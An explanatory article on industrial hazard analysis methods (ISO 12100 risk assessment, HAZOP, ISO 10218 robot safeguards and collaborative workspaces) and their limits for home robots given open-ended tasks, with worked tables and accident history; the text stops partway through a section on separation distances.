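# Industrial hazard analysis methods and their limits for open-world robot tasks

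## What a hazard analysis is and why it starts by setting limits

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, usually done before anyone uses it. Engineers carry it out on chemical plants, aircraft, lifts, machine tools and industrial robots. For a factory robot, the search produces a list of hazards, such as the arm hitting someone, the gripper dropping its load or a hose bursting. The engineers then address each hazard by changing the design, putting up a fence, capping the speed or adding a stop. Most factory robots repeat a job that their designers knew in full beforehand.

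There are several ways to make the list. HAZOP, which comes from the chemical industry, is a search for deviations from a written design. STPA, a newer method, is a search for commands that would be dangerous in a given context. Machine builders mostly follow the risk assessment procedure in ISO 12100, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Risk assessment is a good place to start because the other methods also depend on its first step, which is to write down what the machine is, where it stands and what it is for.

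Setting limits takes an afternoon for some machines. For example, a designer can describe the job of a robot arm that takes flat metal blanks from a feeder and loads them into a press, which stamps them into parts. A home robot might have similar motors and grippers, but its designer can't describe the job it will do when its owner says "clean the kitchen".

### Harm, hazard and risk

The current edition of ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), defines the basic terms. Harm is physical injury or damage to health. The standard does not cover damage to property, domestic animals or the environment, so a smashed plate does not count as harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the motion of the press arm. A hazardous situation is any circumstance that exposes a person to a hazard, such as a technician standing between the arm and the press. A hazardous event is one that can cause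 harm, such as the arm starting unexpectedly. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

A hazard and a hazardous situation call for different remedies. A robot arm swinging in an empty enclosure is a hazard, but it creates no hazardous situation because nobody is exposed to it. A fence prevents the hazardous situation by keeping people away from the arm, but it does not remove the hazard.

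In ISO's terms, risk analysis means specifying the limits of the machine, identifying hazards and estimating risk. It becomes a risk assessment once the designer has also judged whether the risk is low enough. Hazard analysis is the broader everyday name for the search for hazards, whichever method the engineers use.

### The ISO 12100 loop

ISO 12100 is the general standard in a family that also includes more specific ones. Some of these cover a single safety aspect or type of safeguard, such as two-hand controls. Others cover one kind of machine, as ISO 10218 does for industrial robots, and take precedence where they depart from ISO 12100. European law contains the same procedure. *Essential health and safety requirements*, an annex to the European Union's 2006 Machinery Directive, requires a manufacturer to determine the limits of the machinery and identify the hazards it can generate.

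ISO prescribes five actions for the designer, in this order: determine the limits of the machine, identify the hazards and hazardous situations, estimate the risk of each, evaluate whether that risk needs reducing, and eliminate the hazard or reduce the risk.

ISO is revising the standard, but the 2010 edition is still current. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the second draft of the revision, keeps the five actions and spells out what goes into each. The first two drafts failed their votes, and a third went out for comment in August 2026. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article from a company that sells risk assessment software, describes the third draft as essentially an editorial revision. The 2025 draft is therefore a fair guide to the details of the loop, though it isn't binding.

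**Limits.** ISO sorts the limits into use, space, time and a remainder that includes the material and the surroundings. For the press arm, a designer might fill in the form like this:

| Limit | Entry for the press arm |
|---|---|
| Use | Pick one blank from the feeder, place it in the press, withdraw. Modes: automatic cycle, programming, clearing a jam. Users: trained operators and maintenance technicians. Others nearby: operators of neighbouring machines, office staff, visitors. |
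| Space | Everything the arm can reach while it holds a blank; standing room for a technician during maintenance; position of the control panel; power connection. |
| Time | Working life of the arm; replacement interval for the gripper pads; service dates. |
| Other | Flat steel blanks of one size, lightly oiled; indoors; normal workshop temperature. |

Nothing here is difficult. The plant bought the arm for this job, and the designer can walk over and measure the floor.

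The designer then identifies hazards by going through the machine's whole life, from transport and assembly to scrapping, and looking at what people do at each stage. ISO lists fifteen human tasks to consider at a minimum, including setting, feeding, clearing a blockage, restarting after an unscheduled stop, and cleaning. The designer also has to consider both normal operation and malfunctions. For example, a bent blank might slip out of the gripper, or power might return after a cut and set the arm moving. Annex B of the standard has tables of example hazards as reminders.

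A gap in this list is serious because a hazard that nobody identified gets no protective measure of its own. ISO explicitly assumes that any hazard on a machine will sooner or later lead to harm unless someone takes a protective measure.

During risk estimation, the designer grades the severity of the harm each hazardous situation could cause, for which ISO suggests slight, serious and death, and notes whether it could affect one person or several. The probability of harm depends on how much time people spend exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether a person could still avoid or limit the harm. For the technician between the arm and the press, the injury could be fatal. Exposure is low if technicians go in once a week and high if they go in every hour to clear a jammed feeder. Escape is unlikely because the arm is fast and the press blocks the way out.

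These estimates are usually rough. ISO says that in many applications only a qualitative estimate is possible, and advises designers to put their resources into reducing risk rather than into absolute precision. It also warns against treating a clean accident record as proof of low risk, which is especially important for any new kind of machine.

**Evaluation.** The designer then decides whether the risk is low enough. The 2025 draft introduces the term "tolerable risk" for the level that society accepts in a given context, with legal requirements as the minimum. French officials objected to the concept in *ISO 12100 evolution and conflict with regulation*, a set of slides from April 2026. They worried that manufacturers would take it as permission to leave in place risks that they could have reduced. According to IBF Solutions, the third draft still contains the disputed diagram. The dispute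 is about how much risk reduction is enough and doesn't affect whether the designer found the hazard.

**Reduction.** Here the order is strict, and ISO calls it the three-step method.

Safer design comes first and is the only stage that can eliminate a hazard. The designer could move the feeder so that nobody has to enter the arm's reach to refill it, or lower the arm's speed and mass. They could also make a crushing gap wide enough for a body part to enter safely or too narrow for it to enter at all.

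The second step is to add safeguards against hazards that design cannot remove, such as a fence around the press arm with a gate that stops the arm when opened. The last step is to inform users about the remaining risks through warnings, operating procedures, training and advice on protective equipment. ISO does not allow this information to replace safe design or safeguards.

The order exists because built-in features tend to keep working, whereas guards fail, and people bypass them and ignore manuals. The designer also has to estimate how tempted people will be to bypass a guard. The temptation grows when the guard slows production or gets in the way of a task.

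The loop then repeats, because protective measures can create new hazards. Once the press arm has a fence, a colleague could close the gate and press start while a technician is inside. The designer adds this hazardous situation to the list and might address it with a key that the arm needs to run and that the technician takes inside.

### Why the first step decides what the others can find

The "use" entry covers both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Intended use follows the information that the maker supplies. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend but that, in ISO's definition, "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". One example is an operator who reaches past the press arm to free a stuck blank because stopping the line would reduce output. ISO gives similar examples of people taking the path of least resistance, losing concentration,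 or feeling pressure to keep the machine running. Children may behave differently from adults. Under the 2025 draft, the assessment excludes misuse that is illegal or not readily predictable.

The designer identifies hazards only within the limits, estimates risk only for the hazards identified, and reduces only the risks estimated. If the designer of the press arm forgets the crew that cleans at night, the analysis will leave out that crew, however carefully the designer estimates severity. Repeating the loop helps when a new guard creates a new problem or when new information arrives, but it helps much less with a use that nobody thought of.

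Changing one entry on the form can change the list of hazards. In ISO's example, a band saw for meat and a band saw for wood may be nearly the same machine, but the designer cannot reuse the assessment of one for the other without assessing the risks of the different material.

The definition of a machine also assumes a known job. ISO defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined together "for a specific application". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the 2006 directive for machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, uses the same phrase. It classes an assembly that cannot in itself perform a specific application as "partly completed machinery". In ISO 12100, "task" refers to what people do at or near the machine, whose own job needs no list because it is assumed to be settled already.

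If the maker of the home robot filled in the same form, the time row would be easy, because batteries and joints have a working life and the maker can set service dates. The use row would stay blank, because "clean the kitchen" does not specify which objects the robot will pick up, which tools or products it will use, or when the job is done, and the owner may ask for something else tomorrow. The space row would also stay blank. The maker knows how far the arm can reach, but not what room it will be in, who will be there, or whether the job will take the robot out of the kitchen.

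The maker could write "general household work" in the use row, but a designer cannot work through the materials, movements and malfunctions of "general household work" as they can for one blank going into one press. A narrower entry, such as wiping dry worktops, would make the analysis possible again but describe a much less useful robot. Even then, if the robot responds to ordinary speech, it is readily predictable that owners will ask it for other things, so those requests come back into the analysis as foreseeable misuse. The European Union requires instructions to warn against wrong uses "that experience has shown might occur", and there is little experience with a new kind of robot.

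The 2025 draft of the ISO revision requires designers to consider limits on the use of artificial intelligence, such as the type of data used to train it, and lists unintended "self-evolving behaviour" among the causes of malfunction. Both additions concern the software, and neither specifies what the owner will ask the robot to do.

### An open environment and an open set of tasks

The home robot's two blank rows are separate problems. A robot works in an open environment when its designer does not know the surroundings in advance, and it has an open set of tasks when the designer does not know the jobs in advance. A robot vacuum cleaner works in an open environment because every home is different, but its set of tasks is hardly open, since the job is always to clean the floor. An arm on a fenced laboratory bench that carries out any typed request has an open set of tasks in a closed environment.

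Safety standards have made some room for open environments. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), or ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, including mobile ones that fetch and carry for people. It applies all the risk assessment requirements of ISO 12100 and directs designers to pay particular attention to unexpected floor surfaces, people or pets that jump in front of the robot, uncertainty about the objects it will handle, and wrong decisions by the robot itself. Where appropriate, it also extends protection to pets and property. But ISO states that whether a risk is acceptable depends on the application and the intended use. The 2024 draft of its successor, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), covers robots with "multiple intended uses", but somebody still has to list those uses before the robot ships.

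An unknown job weakens a hazard analysis more than an unknown home does. When the job is known but the home is not, the designer usually knows which questions to ask, such as whether there is a staircase, whether the floor is wet, or whether someone is in the way. Sensors can answer many of these questions while the robot is working, and the designer can decide beforehand that the robot will slow down or stop if the answers are bad. When the job is unknown, the designer does not know all the questions to ask.

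A maker can still analyse a robot's battery, the pinch points in its joints, its chance of tipping over and the force of a collision without knowing what the owner will ask it to do. ISO 13482 has clauses on charging, robot shape, motion and contact with moving parts. Likewise, the fence around the laboratory arm keeps people away from the arm's motion whatever the request. But it doesn't protect them from toxic gas if someone asks the arm to mix two chemicals that produce it, because that hazard comes from the job rather than the arm.

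## HAZOP: looking for deviations from a design (1960s onward)

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, starts from a written description of what a plant or process should do. A team goes through the description piece by piece, asks how each piece could turn out differently, and works out whether the difference could hurt someone or stop production. The method therefore suits jobs that somebody has already described in detail, as chemical engineers normally do when they design a plant.

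### From a phenol plant to an international standard

HAZOP came out of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a large British chemical company. Chemical plants grew quickly in the 1960s, and some of the new ones ran badly. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls one plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and another that closed permanently within six months of starting up. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, a guidance page from the UK Ministry of Defence, ICI also concluded that the quality of its design reviews depended too heavily on who took part, and wanted a formal technique that engineers could apply to any new plant.

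It found one in method study, the practice of breaking work into steps and questioning each step. ICI managers already used a version called "critical examination" to test their decisions. *Trevor Kletz*, Flavell-While's profile of the ICI safety adviser who later championed HAZOP, credits production manager Ken Gee with applying it to the design of a new phenol plant. The team had three members, according to the Society of Chemical Industry article *Safety first* (2016). They met three days a week for four months and found many hazards and operating problems that ICI would otherwise have missed. Crawley dates this work to 1964 and the first trial of the full method to 1968.

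Other companies became interested in HAZOP after 1974, when an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Staff had modified the plant by building a bypass pipe around a cracked vessel without fully assessing the new risks (Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2022, *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*). The pipe leaked and the vapour exploded. The first HAZOP course outside ICI opened soon afterwards and was fully booked.

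The offshore oil, food and water industries later adopted the method. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it as a standard, IEC 61882, in 2001. The second edition, IEC (2016), defines harm more broadly than ISO 12100 does, to include damage to property, such as a smashed plate, and to the environment.

### The procedure

A HAZOP team has a leader, usually someone to keep the record, and specialists from several disciplines, including people who can represent the designer and the user. The leader's job is to make the others think. Crawley advises the leader to challenge what people say but never to identify a hazard for them, even one the leader has seen before, because the team would lose motivation.

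The team first divides the system into parts small enough that it can clearly state the purpose of each. A part can be a length of pipe, a vessel or a step in a procedure. Complex or dangerous systems need smaller parts.

For each part, the team writes down the design intent, which IEC defines as the behaviour the designer wants or specifies for the part's properties. For a pipe, the properties might include the material, where it comes from, where it goes, its flow, its temperature and its pressure. The team then combines each property with each of a short list of guide words. These are IEC's basic guide words and the four it adds for timing and sequence, with examples that mostly follow Mocellin and colleagues:

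| Guide word | Meaning | Example from a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Complete negation of the design intent | No flow |
| More | Quantitative increase | Higher temperature |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Lower flow |
| As well as | Qualitative modification or increase | Impurities in the liquid |
| Part of | Qualitative modification or decrease | Only some of the fluid transferred |
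| Reverse | Logical opposite of the design intent | Liquid flowing backwards |
| Other than | Complete substitution | Wrong material transferred |
| Early | Relative to clock time | A step that starts too soon |
| Late | Relative to clock time | A step that starts too late |
| Before | Relating to order or sequence | Heating before mixing instead of after |
| After | Relating to order or sequence | Mixing after heating instead of before |

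Some combinations, such as "reverse" with temperature, are meaningless, and the leader usually strikes them out beforehand. For each deviation that could happen, the team looks for causes, works out the consequences, notes the existing safeguards and recommends any further action. Mocellin and colleagues advise teams to judge the consequences as if the protective devices in the design were absent. Otherwise a team could dismiss a burst vessel as impossible because it has a relief valve, and nobody would record how much depends on that valve.

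The HAZOP team leaves most of the redesign to others. Mocellin and colleagues say that trying to solve problems during the session is a common source of error.

### A pipe and a press arm

Suppose a pipe feeds a reactor in which two liquids react and give off heat. The pipe's design intent is to carry 20 litres a minute of the first liquid from a storage tank, through a cooler, into the reactor at 15 °C.

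"More" temperature means the liquid arrives too warm, perhaps because deposits have clogged the cooler or the cooling water has failed. The reaction then speeds up and gives off heat faster than the reactor can lose it, and the rising pressure could burst the vessel. The plant already has a temperature alarm and a relief valve. The team might recommend adding a device that stops the pump when the liquid gets too warm.

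"Reverse" flow means the reactor's contents run back towards the storage tank. This could happen if the pump stops while the reactor is under pressure and the one-way valve in the pipe sticks open. The second liquid would then enter the tank, which is full of the first liquid and has no cooling. The one-way valve is the only safeguard, so the team might ask for a second valve that closes whenever the pump stops.

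The guide words are prompts, and teams use them loosely. The ASEMS example of refuelling a ship at sea lists a burst hose under "more flow" because fuel pours out of the break. Crawley thinks leaders should go further and ask questions such as what would happen if a particular pump tripped, instead of reciting "no, flow".

The same search works on a robot's job, because a part can be a step in a procedure. For the press arm, one step is "place blank", and its design intent might read: "put one flat blank fully into the press while the press is open". Four guide words give these rows:

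| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No:** the arm drops the blank on the way | Worn gripper pads | A technician enters the arm's reach to pick it up | Gate that stops the arm when opened | Add a tray that brings dropped blanks out under the fence |
| **Late:** the blank arrives when the press is already closing | A worn joint slows the arm; the press runs on its own timer | The press closes on the gripper and throws out fragments | Fence | Let the press close only after a signal that the arm is clear |
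| **Other than:** the arm places two blanks instead of one | Oil sticks them together | The press tool cracks | Fence | Measure thickness at the feeder |
| **Part of:** the blank lies only partly in the press | The blank slips in the gripper; scrap is in the way | The press throws out a bent blank | Fence | Add a position sensor in the press |

In the first row, the dropped blank is harmless, but someone could be hurt going to fetch it. The other three rows rely on the fence to stop flying metal. A designer might have put up that fence only to keep people away from the arm, so the team would want to know whether it is strong enough.

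### What the team needs before it starts

The rows for the press arm are easy to write because the design intent is specific. The team can look for deviations from "one", "flat", "fully" and "while the press is open". A home robot's instruction to "clean the kitchen" gives the team far fewer details to check. The guide word "late" has no meaning without a deadline, and "other than" has no meaning without a list of the things the robot should touch.

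IEC requires an accurate and complete description of the system before the study. The description is usually a set of drawings, and the team considers only what appears on them. Crawley gives the example of a drain on a refrigeration system. The drawing had the standard symbol for a one-way valve, which doesn't indicate the type. The installed valve had a spring too strong for the system's pressure to push open, so oil could not drain out, and the HAZOP missed the problem.

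HAZOP also needs a stable design intent. A finished study must match the final design, and IEC advises regular reviews to check whether the intent or the hazards have changed. This is hard in university laboratories, where the work keeps changing. Mocellin and colleagues point out that researchers frequently change their reagents and operating conditions, and ask at what point they should have to reconvene a review committee. A master's degree takes less than two years, so a student can't go through dozens of revisions and several hundred hours of meetings. For such changes, Mocellin and colleagues recommend a less onerous method. HAZOP struggles to keep up with changes of task even in a laboratory, which has skilled people, a known room and labelled bottles, and a home robot might get several new tasks in a morning.

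The study also needs a boundary. For the reactor pipe, it could run from the storage tank to the reactor inlet. In *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, Guiochet (2016) adapts the method to diagrams of a robot's tasks and warns that results become questionable when the boundary is too large or poorly defined.

Finally, the team must already know a good deal about the system. In *Hazard Analysis Techniques for Mobile Construction Robots*, Seward, Bradley and Margrave (1994) considered HAZOP for an autonomous excavator and judged it more appropriate for existing technology. They also thought no single method was enough for autonomous robots. One difficulty is what they called secondary hazards, which arise when a robot acts on another object, for example by knocking over a container of toxic material. A team can foresee that accident only if it knows such containers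 may be nearby.

### Size, skill and missed hazards

The number of combinations grows quickly. A system with 40 parts, five properties per part and seven guide words has 40 × 5 × 7 = 1,400 combinations to consider. In Guiochet's analysis of a robot that helps patients stand up, a single task with nine conditions and six guide words gave 54 possible deviations.

Those figures cover only single deviations. To consider every pair as well, the team with 1,400 cells would have to check 979,300 pairs. ASEMS notes that HAZOP concentrates on single failures, and suggests fault tree analysis. That method works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it, so it helps only with accidents that somebody has already thought of.

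ICI wanted a formal method because its reviews depended too much on the people taking part, but ASEMS still lists dependence on the leader and the team among HAZOP's disadvantages. Crawley describes leaders in the 1980s who had only a few days' exposure to the method and recited the guide words in staccato. He also warns that a team can become mentally fatigued in less than five minutes, and advises leaders to stop when this happens. Baybutt (2014) argues in *Design intent for hazard and operability studies* that teams who work from a short checklist of properties probably miss scenarios, and that they should consider the full design intent. Mocellin and colleagues add that the orderly format can make a study feel complete without guaranteeing that it is.

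Crawley gives a rough estimate of how often teams miss a hazard. Some hazards come up twice, under different combinations of property and guide word. If a team overlooks such a hazard with probability *F* each time, the probability of missing it both times is *F*². A team that misses one in ten on each pass would then miss only one in a hundred of these hazards. But this holds only if the two chances are independent, and often they won't be. If the drawing is misleading, as it was for the valve with the strong spring, it will mislead the team both times.

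HAZOP also has successes on record. In 1984, a HAZOP of drilling on the Clyde offshore platform found that a surge of gas could blow out a liquid seal in the equipment that separates gas from drilling mud, and the designers made the seal deeper. A seal of this kind failed in the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and Crawley believes the changes on Clyde could have reduced the damage there. This is good evidence that HAZOP can find serious hazards, but little evidence of how many a typical study misses, because engineers usually learn of a missed hazard only when something goes wrong.

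### When the intended action is the dangerous one

Better drawings and a better team would ease most of these problems, but they would not change the fact that every guide word describes a departure from the design intent. HAZOP can therefore miss a hazard in the intent itself. Suppose a laboratory arm has the instruction "pour 200 millilitres of bleach into the acidic cleaner", a mixture that gives off toxic chlorine gas. With "no", the arm pours nothing and nobody is hurt. "Less" produces less gas, "late" delays it, and "more" produces more. None of these deviations covers the case in which the arm follows the instruction exactly and releases chlorine.

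Under the IEC standard, the design intent is the baseline for a HAZOP study, and verifying it is outside the study's scope. The study leader should make sure that the design intent is accurate and correct as a condition for going ahead.

Defenders of HAZOP could fairly reply that no competent team would miss the chlorine. To work out the consequences of "more", somebody has to know what happens when the two liquids mix, and a chemist would object at once. Crawley reports a similar real case. The 2015 edition of a HAZOP guide he co-wrote included a study of a written procedure, which found that the original procedure was itself dangerous. He describes the exercise as a partial return to HAZOP's roots in method study, whose purpose was to question the work itself. IEC also tells designers to identify all reasonably foreseen uses and misuses of the system, and tells teams to consider abnormal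 conditions.

A good team questions the design intent, although not every practitioner wants that to happen during a HAZOP. Feltoe (2013) warns that a HAZOP can turn into a design review because its questions expose unresolved issues. If the leader prevents this, the team may rely on wrong assumptions about how the plant will operate. Crawley calls HAZOP an audit and wants project teams to find the major problems earlier, in the hazard studies that come before it. In ICI's system, HAZOP was the third of six studies. A chemical company that follows such a sequence has a chance to reject a dangerous reaction before anyone draws the pipes.

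This answer works well for a chemical plant, where a few weeks of expert scrutiny are short compared with the years the process may stay the same. It also works for the press arm, whose team has to ask only once whether putting a steel blank into a press is sensible. In both cases, people who understand the job catch the harmful intent, and they need time to examine it before the machine starts. But the owner of a home robot supplies a new intent with every request and usually expects the robot to start immediately.

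## Fenced robots, shared workspaces and ISO 10218 (1979 to 2025)

Moving a steel blank from a feeder to a press is harmless if nobody is in the way. Many factory robots do jobs like this, so their safety engineers worry less than chemical engineers do about the job itself, and more about keeping people away from a heavy arm that may move at any moment. At first they relied on fences. Later they let some robots work beside people under limits on speed, distance and force. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers both arrangements.

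### The first deaths

On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, became the first person known to have died in a robot accident. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the plant had a one-ton robot that fetched parts from storage. Williams was getting a part from a storage bin himself when the robot's arm hit him in the head. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports that the robot kept working and nobody found him for half an hour. His family sued, claiming that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury ordered the manufacturer to pay $10 million.

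In Japan's first known robot-related death, in 1981, a repairman climbed over the fence around a running robot, which pushed him into a grinding machine. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes this case and three more from Japan. One worker climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part, another restarted a robot before getting clear of it, and a third was still within reach of a welding robot when a colleague switched it on.

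Sanderson and colleagues at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated a death at a Michigan die-casting plant in July 1984. The robot took castings out of one machine, dipped them in a tank and put them in a trimming press. A safety rail with a gate ran along two sides of its workspace, but left openings of 81 and 48 centimetres beside the machines. An operator with 15 years' experience, who had finished a week-long robot course three weeks earlier, went in while the robot was running, perhaps to clean up scrap metal. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel "safety pole" meant to stop the arm if it swung out of control, and he died five days later.

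Sanderson and colleagues thought that the main cause may have been the operator's own behaviour, since his training had warned him not to go in. In ISO 12100's terms, though, his entry was reasonably foreseeable misuse, because colleagues had seen him inside the rail before with the robot running, and the openings made it easy to enter. The pole was also a hazard that a protective measure had created. According to the US CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), neither the operator nor his fellow workers seem to have recognised it. The company later replaced the rail with a chain-link fence.

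Sanderson and colleagues report that in all five cases an experienced worker went in to fix a problem, and the robot struck the worker from behind and crushed them against other equipment.

### What later records show

Layne, also at NIOSH, ran a keyword search of the US census of fatal work injuries for 1992 to 2017 and found 41 deaths involving robots. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the deaths, and in 32 the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance. The records describe the maintenance in 17 cases, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The true figures may be higher, because many entries give little detail and Layne believes the search missed some deaths.

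*Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015) reports that a search of incident reports held by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, found 27 robot-related deaths between 1984 and 2013. This is fewer than the 32 that Layne found in the shorter period from 1992 to 2012. Either count is a tiny share of deaths at work, which came to 4,585 in the United States in 2013 alone. The number of robot-related deaths stayed roughly flat, at seven to nine in each period of about five years, while the number of robots that factories worldwide installed each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has probably fallen, although Layne does not calculate a rate.

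Non-fatal accidents are far more common and follow a similar pattern. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43% and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened during operation, but typically in unusual situations, such as an operator removing debris without stopping the robot properly. In Japan, Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) also found that the most common cause was people entering the robot's working area for maintenance and inspection. Davison's *How Does the Accident in Germany Affect Industrial Robot Safety?* describes the 2015 death of a contractor who was setting up a robot from inside its safeguarded space at a Volkswagen plant in Baunatal, Germany.

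These counts leave out the accidents that robots prevent by taking over dangerous work. A study of 15 manufacturing industries in 18 European countries from 2011 to 2019, summarised by the think tank ITIF (2025), found that a 10% increase in robot density was associated with 2% fewer injuries. That fits the accident records. Fences seem to protect people well during the robot's routine work, and less well during the jobs people do when it malfunctions.

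### Inside a robot cell

Engineers call the robot, its tools, its workpieces and its safeguards a robot cell. The traditional cell has a fence that nobody can reach over or through. People enter through a gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. Closing the gate should not restart the robot. Someone has to press a reset button outside the fence, from a spot where they can check that the cell is empty.

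Blanks and finished parts also have to pass through the fence. Where the opening is large enough for a person, the integrator (the company that assembles the cell) can put a light curtain across it, a row of light beams that stops the robot when something breaks them. The curtain has to be far enough from the robot that the arm stops before a person walking through can reach it. Floor scanners and pressure-sensitive mats also stop the robot when they detect someone.

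A safeguard triggers a protective stop, while a person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button. Both must be safety-rated, meaning their sensors, wiring and software meet a set level of reliability. Designers often use two independent channels so that one broken wire can't disable the stop.

Programming a robot often requires a person inside the fence. The programmer typically stands near the arm and uses a handheld control, called a teach pendant, to guide the arm to each position to be recorded. OSHA advises limiting every part of the application to 250 millimetres per second during this work, which gives the programmer a chance to step away. The pendant also has an enabling switch that the programmer must hold in a middle position. The robot stops if the programmer lets go or squeezes hard, because people may do either in a panic.

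For repairs, technicians switch the power off and put a personal lock on the switch so that nobody else can turn it on. This would have helped in a case OSHA describes, where a worker accidentally tripped a power switch while a colleague was servicing a robot, and the arm struck the colleague's hand.

### Why stopping usually makes a cell safe

All these safeguards rest on the premise that a robot without power is safe. A gate switch can stop the robot regardless of why someone opened the gate or what the robot was doing. If stopping is always safe, the designer can use the same response for a lost visitor, a sensor fault and a broken cable.

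Stopping the press arm is safe because of how its cell is built. The arm is bolted to the floor, and brakes hold its joints when the power goes off. The blank in its gripper is cold, so a delay does not damage it, and an unexpected stop only reduces production. A robot that balances on two legs, however, falls over when it loses power.

Even in a factory, stopping a robot can leave a person in danger. When the robot in Michigan stalled against the operator, it kept pressing on his chest because it was still driving toward the end of its programmed movement. His colleagues could not free him with the first teach pendant and had to fetch another from a second robot. Cutting the power would have ended the push, but brakes that hold an arm in place can also pin a person against a pole. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has a section on moving a robot without drive power.

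According to OSHA, springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders can still hold energy after a robot stops. A leaking hydraulic line can let an arm drop on someone. A robot can also injure someone when it restarts. In one of OSHA's examples, a worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. When the sensor began working again, the robot resumed its programmed path and struck the worker.

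Injury claims provide a rough check on the premise. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved a week or less off work. The robot had power in 48.5% of the claims and no power in 18.8%, and the descriptions of the rest did not make this clear. Cutting the power removes the danger of sudden movement, the most common cause of death, but people can still strain their backs lifting a robot part or trip over the equipment.

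### Risk assessment, task by task

A robot maker usually sells an arm without a gripper or a program. The integrator adds these, decides where the robot will stand, and assesses the risks of the complete system. A factory that assembles its own cell takes on the integrator's duties. OSHA points integrators to a task-based method from the Robotic Industries Association, a US trade body. The method applies the ISO 12100 loop to each task that each person does around the robot.

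The integrator lists every task, who does it and the hazards that person could meet. The integrator then rates severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm as in ISO 12100, assuming no safeguards. After choosing safeguards, the integrator rates the risk again and tests whether they work.

For the press arm, part of the assessment might look like this:

| Task and person | Hazard | Severity, exposure, avoidance | Safeguard | Test |
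|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator refills the feeder several times a shift | Arm hits the operator | Serious, high, not possible | Feeder that the operator fills from outside the fence | Measure whether a hand can reach the arm through the opening |
| Technician clears a jam every few hours | Arm restarts and crushes the technician against the press | Serious, high, not possible | Interlocked gate that stops both arm and press; reset button outside | Open the gate in mid-cycle and time the stop; try to restart with the gate open |
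| Programmer adjusts a position once a month | Arm moves towards the programmer | Serious, low, not possible at full speed | Reduced speed; enabling switch | Measure the speed; release the switch, then squeeze it |
| Technician replaces gripper pads once a week | Colleague turns the power on | Serious, low, unlikely | Personal lock on the power switch; release of compressed air | Try to start the arm with the lock in place |
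| Cleaner mops the floor every night | Arm starts from a pause | Serious, high, not possible | Same gate; no cleaning inside without a lock | Ask the night crew to show how they clean the cell |

The second row shows why the integrator has to consider the whole cell. A gate that stopped only the arm would let the technician reach into a moving press. The last test is needed because the crew may not follow the written procedure. The integrator needs to know if the cleaners prop the gate open or reach under the fence with a mop.

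The table would be longer for a real cell, but the integrator can complete it and check for omissions by watching a shift.

Real assessments are less thorough. Lee and colleagues examined three from large Korean electronics companies, which identified 27, 10 and 33 hazards. Most were mechanical. None of the assessments considered personal factors such as the operator's mental state, although the study found such factors behind about two-thirds of the accidents, and Lee and colleagues want assessors to include them. That figure should be treated with care, because their method includes personal factors among its categories of causes, and it is easy to blame a person who has reached into a running machine. If a machine jams every hour, improving the feeder would probably help more than studying the technician's concentration.

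### Taking down the fence

A fence gets in the way when a person and a robot have to work on the same object, for example when a robot holds a heavy gearbox while a worker fits the screws. ISO calls this a collaborative application if the person and the running robot share a workspace under specified limits. Nelson Shea (2025) explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that such an application still needs safeguards, but these can be scanners, light curtains or functions built into the robot. She led the ISO group that revised the standard and works for Universal Robots, which makes robot arms for this kind of work.

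The 2025 edition describes three ways to run a collaborative application. In hand-guided control, a person steers the arm directly. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track people, and the robot slows or stops to keep a safe distance. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people but must not hit or squeeze them too hard. An integrator can combine these methods or use a monitored standstill, in which the robot stays powered but must not move while someone is close.

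### Keeping a distance

Speed and separation monitoring, like the fenced cell, assumes that a stopped robot is safe. It replaces the fence with a minimum distance between the robot and any person, large enough for the robot to stop before they touch. The formula for this distance, given in the 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066, adds margins for error to the distance the person and the robot could move towards each other before the robot stops.

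Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second, the specification's default when the person's speed is not measured. The arm is moving towards the person at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds.

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
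| Arm moves before it starts braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Arm moves while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| **Total before margins** | | **0.89 m** |

The first margin covers how far a hand or arm can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Two others cover errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. Depending on the sensors, these margins can add a good deal to the 0.89 metres.

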